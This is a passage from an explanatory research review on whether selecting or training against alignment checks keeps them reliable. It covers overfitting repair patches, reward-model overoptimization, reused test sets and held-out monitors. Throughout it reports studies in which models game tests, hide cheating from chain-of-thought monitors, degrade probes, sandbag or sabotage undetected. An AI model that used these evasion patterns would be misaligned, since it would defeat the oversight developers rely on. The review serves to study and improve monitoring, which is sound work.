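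He compares the test to finding a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. Most people who can do it on the spot know French. But if you advertise the sentence and a large prize in advance, people who know no French will look up the translation.

How much selection helps depends on the candidates and the test. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

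The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example it is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. He concedes that the real numbers may be much worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Five such tests would raise it to about 24% if their errors were independent, but the developer would have to discard many more models to find one that passed all five.

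A reply to MacDermott uses the same formula to argue that training on a test can still be the better choice. Training may make the test less informative, but it may also make more of the models aligned, and the result depends on both. These numbers are invented:

| What the developer does | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws again, with no training on the test | 10% | 9 | 50% |
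| Trains on the test, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trains on the test, which helps a little | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Trains on the test, which helps a lot | 60% | 1 | 60% |

The result in the last row is most plausible if training applies the test early, while a model's values are still forming and it can't yet fake a pass. According to the reply, a short distance between failing and passing models also doesn't determine which way training will go, since the rest of training may push harder in another direction. This is a fair criticism of the 10% figure, but it doesn't show that real training would produce the result in the last row.

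Another objection is that the draws aren't independent. The same few people think up most of the ideas, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Suppose there is a one-half chance that none of the ideas can work and a one-half chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%. But if none can work, the developer will keep going until a misaligned model passes. If 20% work, 69% of the models that pass are aligned. The overall chance that the passing model is aligned is therefore about 35%, and a developer who has already discarded a long run of models should put it lower.

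### Program repair and the shortage of correct patches

Some program repair tools closely resemble MacDermott's procedure. TrpAutoRepair makes one random edit at a time, deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, and keeps the edit if the program then passes its tests. The better-known GenProg instead repeatedly combines and alters the patches that pass the most tests.

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and TrpAutoRepair on bugs in short programs that students had written for a first programming course (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated automatically from a correct solution. The tools used the instructor's tests to find patches, and the researchers held out the generated tests. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the 778 buggy programs and TrpAutoRepair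 for 57.1%. With either tool, the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests.

Patches generalized better when the tools had more tests. They generalized much worse when the two sets of tests swapped roles, so that the automatic ones guided the repair. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix anything. The students' own fixes also overfit, and the tools did no worse.

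GenProg uses test results to steer its search and TrpAutoRepair doesn't, which could lead GenProg's patches to exploit the tests more. GenProg's patches did only slightly worse on held-out tests, passing 68.7% on average against 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair's. But this isn't a strong comparison of steered and random search. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) explain in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most of the bugs in GenProg's usual benchmark cause only one test to fail. Nearly every patch therefore gets the same score until one passes every test, which gives GenProg little information to guide its search.

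Qi and colleagues checked the published patches of three tools on bugs in large, real programs. GenProg was supposed to have repaired 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of these, no patch gave the right output even on the tests used to accept it, because of errors in the evaluation scripts. Some scripts checked only that the program had exited normally. Among the patches that really did pass, few were correct:

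| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a patch that passed | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair (TrpAutoRepair under a later name) | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the passing patches, including 104 of GenProg's 110, amounted to deleting something. If the tests hardly touch a feature, removing it can get rid of the failure without causing another. Some of these patches also removed security checks. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, as many as the best of the other tools.

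When GenProg was rerun with tests that exposed the faults in its earlier patches, it produced no patches. It makes random edits, without learning to fool the tests, and these edits seldom include a correct repair. Another tool's range of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. This is like MacDermott's pessimistic case, where selection does little good because there are almost no sound candidates to select. Stronger tests did help in one way, since a developer who gets no patch knows that the tool has failed.

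A second, different filter can remove many bad patches. Yang (2017) describes a tool that generates new inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors, so nobody has to specify the correct outputs. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75.2%) from several repair tools.

### Patches written by language models

Language models write far better patches than random editing produces, so the same kind of selection should now give better results. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, which counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests.

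*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems. It added tests for code that the original tests had missed, then generated plausible but incorrect patches and added more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

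So about four in five passing patches survived the stronger tests, whereas GenProg produced correct patches for only two of the 18 defects where its patches passed the tests. The bugs and standards of correctness differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest the quality of the candidates matters a great deal. The figure for language models may still be too high, since even the stronger tests will miss some errors.

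Part of the problem was the choice of tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers' own fix had changed, so a patch could break something covered by the other files and still pass. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these tests may reject a different solution that works.

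Software maintainers apply a higher standard than any of these tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

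Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were just badly written, which the tests weren't meant to detect. METR notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The newest model it tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, so the share of patches rejected may have changed.

### Rejecting answers from a model that cheats

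Baker and colleagues compared selecting against their chain-of-thought monitor with training against it, a comparison missing from the repair experiments. They drew up to 32 answers from a model, stopping when the monitor accepted one. They did this with the model that had been penalized for setting off the monitor and with the one trained only to pass the tests. Discarding answers made practically no difference to the penalized model, which had already learned not to set off the monitor.

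As the previous section described, the penalized model did better early in training but later cheated more than the other model did with discarding. Its early lead held even when the other model had up to 32 draws. By the middle of training, though, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the other model's answers, leaving none to use.

If the monitor would accept only 2% of a model's answers, for example, it will reject all 32 draws about half the time. Drawing that many answers takes a lot of compute, but the developer can see from the rejections that something is wrong. The developer had no such warning when the penalized model failed.

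Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method affects the answers that pass the monitor. Rejecting flagged answers doesn't change the ratio of honest work to undetected cheating among these answers, but reinforcement learning can shift it toward whichever is easier to learn and earns more reward.

Selection can still fail if the model cheats more often. If a monitor catches 99% of cheating and never flags honest work, about 1% of the accepted answers are cheating when half of the model's answers are honest. When only 2% are honest, that figure rises to about 33%. In the experiment, the monitor's recall on the unpenalized model rose, which offset some of this effect, but a developer can't count on that.

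### Choosing the highest score

If the draws in MacDermott's procedure are independent, a model that passes on the hundredth draw is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first, so the number of draws doesn't affect the quality of the result. Best-of-N sampling instead takes the answer with the highest score, so every extra draw raises the score needed to win, and the winner may be an answer that the checker badly overrates.

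*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect and compared it with that of reinforcement learning. The checker was a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against a small model and treated the gold model's score as the true one.

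They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original model's. For best-of-N, they calculated the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms, which comes to about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With either method, the true score rose and then fell. The peaks in the table follow from setting the slope of each fitted curve to zero:

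| Method | True score at distance d | Peak | Back to the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

Here α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

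Random error in the checker can't explain the decline. Suppose the checker's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing a higher score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the true score rises half as fast as the checker's, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the checker was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, a checker might learn to favor length and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization.

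For a given KL divergence, best-of-N went further than reinforcement learning in both improving the answers and spoiling them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier findings that best-of-N often achieves a better win rate than reinforcement learning for its KL divergence, and that the usual formula for best-of-N's divergence gives only an upper bound. But Gao and colleagues think KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because a model can change a great deal without affecting either the checker score or the true score. When they compared the methods at the same checker score, the true scores were much closer. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher peak true score.

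For the same gain in score, selection exploits a checker's flaws no less than training does. It is usually safer in practice because strong selection requires so many answers. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The true score then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. A developer would have to draw about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each step starts from where the last one ended.

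The decline occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which don't use one.

### When more draws make things worse

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when best-of-N starts to fail on problems that have a right answer. Best-of-N picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of correct and wrong answers matter most when there are few draws, but with many draws the winner comes from whichever group has more extreme high scores.

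If both groups' scores follow bell curves, and wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The turning point comes at roughly:

N* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

where μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1. If it is 1.2 for wrong answers, the turning point is at about 270,000 draws. If it is 1.4, the turning point is at about 23. A developer would hardly notice the difference between those two checkers in an ordinary accuracy test.

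Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers from each language model to each problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of draws grew. They propose fitting two bell curves to the scores as they come in, estimating when accuracy will start to fall, and stopping there. This doesn't require labeling answers as correct or wrong. With the reward model that failed most often, the method improved accuracy in cases where extra draws would have lowered it. However, it assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the correct one, which could be false if the checker badly misjudges answers.

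How far a developer can safely push also depends on how much the checker has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true score is at most:

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true scores, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the checker, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information. Collecting more comparisons increases the logarithm only slowly.

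Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With up to 8,192 answers per prompt, best-of-N's highest true score grew in line with the square root of log M. The same pattern held when they reweighted the answers to imitate idealized reinforcement learning. They didn't train a model by reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that real training stays within the same limits.

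### Using one test set many times

Developers rarely draw candidates at random. As MacDermott acknowledges, they use which ones scored well to decide what to try next, so the earlier bound for a fixed set of candidates no longer applies.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 51.6%, which is only slightly misleading. But the developer can also use the scores to combine the lists, by reversing every answer in each list that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. Because each score reveals a little about the answers, the combined list will score about 60% on this test set, but still only 50% on new questions.

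In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a defense for machine learning competitions. It shows a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Competitors therefore learn almost nothing from random guesses, and Blum and Hardt proved that the best displayed score stays close to the truth even after a very large number of submissions.

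Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a more general method the same year, the reusable holdout. It computes the answer to an analyst's question on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training answer; otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out answer with random noise added. This lets the analyst reuse the held-out data for a great many questions, as long as they don't overfit too often.

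Ordinary research with well-known test sets may be less risky than these methods suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been comparing classifiers on the old images for years. Classifiers were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images, which at first looks like serious overfitting.

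But the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the best scores on the old images generally lost the least. If years of selection had favored classifiers that fit quirks of the old test images, the leaders should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. The researchers who built these classifiers were testing ideas for recognizing pictures, not combining random guesses, and most ideas that raise the score on one set of photographs will raise it on another. However, new images labeled in the same way would not reveal mistakes shared by the old and new labels.

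## Whether held-out checkers stay reliable

A test set becomes less reliable when developers act on its results. A held-out checker can fail even if developers never act on its results, because a model that learns to cheat in a way its training monitor misses may also get past a monitor that wasn't used in training.

In 2026, researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on a programming task from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026). The model earned a reward of 1 if its code passed a public test, so it could cheat by writing code that worked only for that test. Honest models scored about 60% at best. One checker gave each answer a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and training subtracted some or all of that score from the reward. With the full penalty, and with honest code receiving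 suspicion scores near 0, cheating earned more reward than honest work once its suspicion score fell below about 0.4.

The researchers used six checkers, training against one in each run and holding out the other five. Claude 3 Haiku served as a weak monitor and DeepSeek-chat as a strong one. Each had two versions, one that read only the model's output and one that also read its chain of thought. The other two checkers were probes, one for deception and one for cheating on these particular problems. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so they could get worse only if the trained model's text changed.

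### Evaded and degraded checkers

The Aether researchers call a checker evaded if cheats get lower suspicion scores than before, and degraded if its scores no longer separate cheats from honest work as well. They measure separation with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest answers) / standard deviation of the scores within each group

A related measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen cheat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

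The scores below are invented and have a standard deviation of 8 in each group. The old threshold is 55, and the new one is halfway between the two averages.

| Checker | Average score, honest | Average score, cheats | d′ | Cheats caught / false alarms, old threshold | Cheats caught / false alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 70 | 3.75 | 97% / 3% | 97% / 3% |
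| Evaded | 20 | 50 | 3.75 | 27% / 0% | 97% / 3% |
| Degraded | 60 | 70 | 1.25 | 97% / 73% | 73% / 27% |

The evaded checker still scores cheats well above honest answers, so lowering its threshold to 35 fully restores it, though it looks broken to a developer who keeps the old threshold of 55. No threshold can restore the degraded checker. To find the right threshold for the evaded checker, the developer needs known cheats and known honest answers from the trained model, since examples from the original model would give 55 again.

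In Aether's runs, held-out checkers seemed more likely to be evaded than degraded, though the researchers weren't sure how seriously to take this. If this result holds up, many held-out checkers that seem to have failed could be made to work again. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector with 57% recall was a similar case.

### How training against one checker affected the others

The model rarely fooled the strong monitor and learned to cheat against it only when the penalty was very low. Training against the strong monitor seemed to make most of the other checkers better at distinguishing cheating from honest work.

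Training against weaker checkers gave worse results. When the model learned to evade one version of the weak monitor, it usually evaded the other version too, and the probes became less accurate. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. These results take into account a slight decline that also occurred in runs with no penalty, probably because the model cheated more as training went on.

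In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weak monitor that read its chain of thought. The model changed how it wrote about its code, which completely fooled the weak monitors, but it also wrote this way about honest code. The strong monitors still gave cheats high scores, but their scores for honest answers rose too. For the strong monitor that read both the reasoning and the output, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810.

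Based on the d′ values in the first and last rows of the table, and assuming the scores followed bell curves, the monitor went from catching 97% of cheats with 3% false alarms to catching 73% with 27% false alarms, even with the best threshold. The probes did worse and ended up giving high scores to everything. A developer would notice this kind of failure because the checker raises far too many flags. The weak monitors would have misled a developer because they raised hardly any.

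The researchers also asked what would happen if a model did fool the strong monitor. When the strong monitor's suspicion scores for cheats fell, the weak monitor's scores fell by at least as much. This suggests that a weak held-out monitor would be of little use for checking a model trained against a strong one. But the strong monitor's scores mostly fell only from about 1.0 to 0.9, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to the case where it is fooled.

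The researchers tested one model in one environment a few dozen times, and many of their estimates have wide margins of error. They also can't explain why training sometimes degraded a held-out checker more than the one used in training. The results are good evidence that training against a probe can weaken a language-model monitor, and vice versa, but not of how large the effect would be in other settings. Before the experiment, the researchers couldn't have predicted whether training against one kind of checker would make the other better or worse.

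### Concealment on unfamiliar tasks

A developer might hold out some tasks instead of a checker, hoping that a model that learns to hide its cheating on the tasks it trained on will still reveal it on new ones. Mitrani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions containing information that gave away which answer would earn the reward, such as the user's mistaken opinion or a leaked score for each answer. They instructed the models to ignore this information but rewarded them for using it. In some runs they penalized the models for revealing what they were doing in their chain of thought, and in others for revealing it in the summary they wrote afterward.

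They trained on three of the four sets, along with 800 ordinary questions, and tested on the fourth. They repeated this with each set left out in turn and with four random seeds. They also tested every model on medical questions in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

In the clearest runs, the models kept cheating on the unfamiliar questions while a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. This happened even when the penalty had applied only to the summary. That result extends the finding of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* to tasks outside training. On the medical questions, models agreed with the user's dangerous belief without revealing why.

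Mitrani and colleagues then rewrote the unfamiliar questions to put the extra information in ordinary sentences instead of between special markers. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor, concealment still carried over in two of the four cases. The model had therefore not just learned to respond to the markers, but the effect was less reliable without them.

The published graphs show the most striking of the four runs in each case, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen. Concealment was also more likely in this setup because the reward favored cheating throughout and the models could cheat without planning it in writing. Still, a low flag rate on new tasks is poor evidence of honesty if the monitor reads the same kind of text as the training monitor did.

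### Measuring what a monitor can detect

To find out whether a monitor still works, developers have to test it on behavior they already know about. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI published in December 2025, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. Their score is:

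g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of sound cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

They chose g-mean² because training changes how often a model misbehaves, which distorts many common measures. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheats and correctly passes 99% of honest answers. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.99 if half the answers are cheats but about 0.66 if only 1% are. Its g-mean², the product of the two 99% rates, is 0.98 in both cases.

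Guan and colleagues establish what the model really did in three ways:

- **Outcome tests** use tasks where the result shows what happened. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated.
- **Process tests** use problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways, such as finding a particle's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those methods in its reasoning.
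- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without it. The monitor should detect the hint's influence.

Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose there are four options, and a model without the hint picks the hinted one 25% of the time. Given the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25). The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of those answers. Guan and colleagues give the monitor a perfect recall score if it flags that many. But the hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of them, so the monitor could get a perfect score and still miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

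Researchers deliberately trained models to have less informative reasoning to check that their tests would detect a loss of monitorability. When the reward discouraged informative reasoning in general, the average score dropped sharply. When it discouraged only three topics, the score fell noticeably on just one of 13 tests, so a developer who had left out that test would have missed the problem.

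### How monitorability changed with training

Guan and colleagues also applied their tests to two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the chain of thought. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not seriously reduced monitorability, but stressed that this conclusion rested on two runs.

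One apparent decline in o3 was a measurement error. It came from a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid revealing a dangerous ability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging late in the run. Many wrong answers were ordinary mistakes that looked like sandbagging, and the monitor's score dropped because it didn't flag them.

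The revised method runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the intervention had a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor, so a chance result can't both qualify a question and distort its score. With this method, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for a reliable score.

The more recent GPT-6 Astra, however, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had previously found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew they were being monitored.

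The decline also appears when models aren't told to evade a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting the decline on OpenAI's standard tests, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower for most output lengths, even with the full context. These results don't identify which part of Astra's training caused the decline.

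The same system card says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flag count alone can't show how much Astra's behavior improved, because it would also have fallen by half if the behavior had stayed the same and the monitor's recall had halved. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including alignment tests that it built after training, and says that the absence of observed failures must be read alongside the limits of monitoring.

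### Fitting a new probe after training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested Neel Nanda's guesses about frozen and retrained probes by computing gradients through probes that read the model's activations.

Frozen probes failed quickly, with the penalty falling to zero while the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate honesty experiment, a model's score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

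The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The new probes detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and dishonesty with AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. Nanda was right that a new probe could still detect harmfulness after training against a frozen one. He had feared that updating the probes would make models unreadable, but these models remained readable.

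This evidence has an important gap because the researchers tested the new probes on labeled examples from the same collection used to fit them, not on the trained models' own remaining failures. A model can represent the difference between honest and dishonest text well and still produce lies that a probe misses. The researchers acknowledge that stronger or longer training might have a different effect.

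The models almost never refused a harmful request outright. They often reinterpreted it as something innocent or produced garbled text. Both kinds of response counted as harmless in the scoring but wouldn't be acceptable in a product. The honesty experiment didn't have this side effect.

### Retraining on part of the deleted knowledge

Monitors and probes inspect a model without changing it. Another outside test trains the model a little more to see whether a supposedly removed flaw comes back. Researchers have used this test to study unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the model can no longer answer questions about the subject, the knowledge may be gone or just harder to access.

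Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If a fact had been different, the weights after unlearning should be no different. They can't check this directly, so they use a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The test has three steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts.
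2. Retrain the model on four-fifths of them.
3. Ask about the remaining fifth.

Retraining an unlearned model on some of the facts can't teach it the others, so if it can then answer questions about them, it must still have had that knowledge after unlearning. In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger retrained models on 628 facts and asked about another 157. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three unlearning methods they tested.

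They checked their reasoning with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on some of them, so the retraining revealed little about the others. But when they taught a model the birthdays and then tried to remove them with unlearning, two of the three methods left less than 35% of that knowledge recoverable. Knowledge added just for an experiment may therefore be easier to delete than knowledge from original training, and testing only on added knowledge can make an unlearning method look better than it is. Experiments with planted backdoors may have the same weakness.

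*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on a few related examples fully restored the missing knowledge, but retraining on unrelated examples did not. Retraining on biology could even restore knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology examples were unlikely to have taught.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's test to develop a more durable method. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where guessing would score about 25%:

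| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, a widely used method | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' addition | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy after unlearning would have chosen the method in the middle row, but the method in the row below was more robust to retraining.

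Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. Most unlearning methods mainly change the directions with the most variation, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. In a simplified analysis, the fraction reversed along a direction is about:

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues' method therefore concentrates its changes in directions with little variance.

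But by this formula, a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% there too, so the knowledge would still be present but harder to recover. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably rebuild these directions, because the corrections from different examples tend to cancel out. Their method was designed to resist this kind of retraining, so the test is no longer fully independent evidence. They acknowledge that they focused on retraining and that other ways of recovering knowledge need separate tests.

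Retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to forget can't prove that the others were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not bring back the rest.

Retraining and probes can give different results. Deeb and Roger note that probes have failed to find much of the unlearned knowledge in models trained with RMU, although other methods could still extract it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe could still identify a suppressed secret perfectly, and the secret returned after one to three steps of training on it. That training could have taught the model the secret again, so the probe is stronger evidence here that the model had never lost it.

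### Choosing what to hold out

A held-out checker is most useful when it uses evidence that training had no reason to change. A monitor that reads the same reasoning as the training monitor is a weak choice, even if a different company made it. Running the model's code on new tests, or retraining the model on some deleted facts to see whether it recovers others, relies less on how the model describes its own behavior.

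If fooling a strong monitor usually means fooling weaker ones, the held-out monitor should also be stronger than the one used in training. But Aether's strong monitor was also the safest one to train against, so developers who hold back their best monitor may make the final test more informative and the model worse.

Whether a held-out checker is independent of the one used in training has to be measured. One proposed experiment would train a model against one of several methods for detecting misbehavior, then measure how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehavior that remains. The Aether researchers suggest reporting how often a held-out checker would fail to catch a cheating model at the end of training, which is closer to what a developer needs to know than a change in d′.

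In the earlier example of a model with a one-half chance of cheating, a clean report from a monitor with 80% recall cut that chance to one in six. If an experiment shows that this kind of training cuts the monitor's recall to 40%, the same clean report leaves a 37.5% chance. A clean report from a second held-out monitor, also with 40% recall, would lower that to about 26% if the two monitors miss cheats independently, but wouldn't lower it if they miss the same ones.

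Checking more than once during training can also help, because the decline in Aether's runs tended to be gradual. It helps only if the developer doesn't keep adjusting the training in response to the results.
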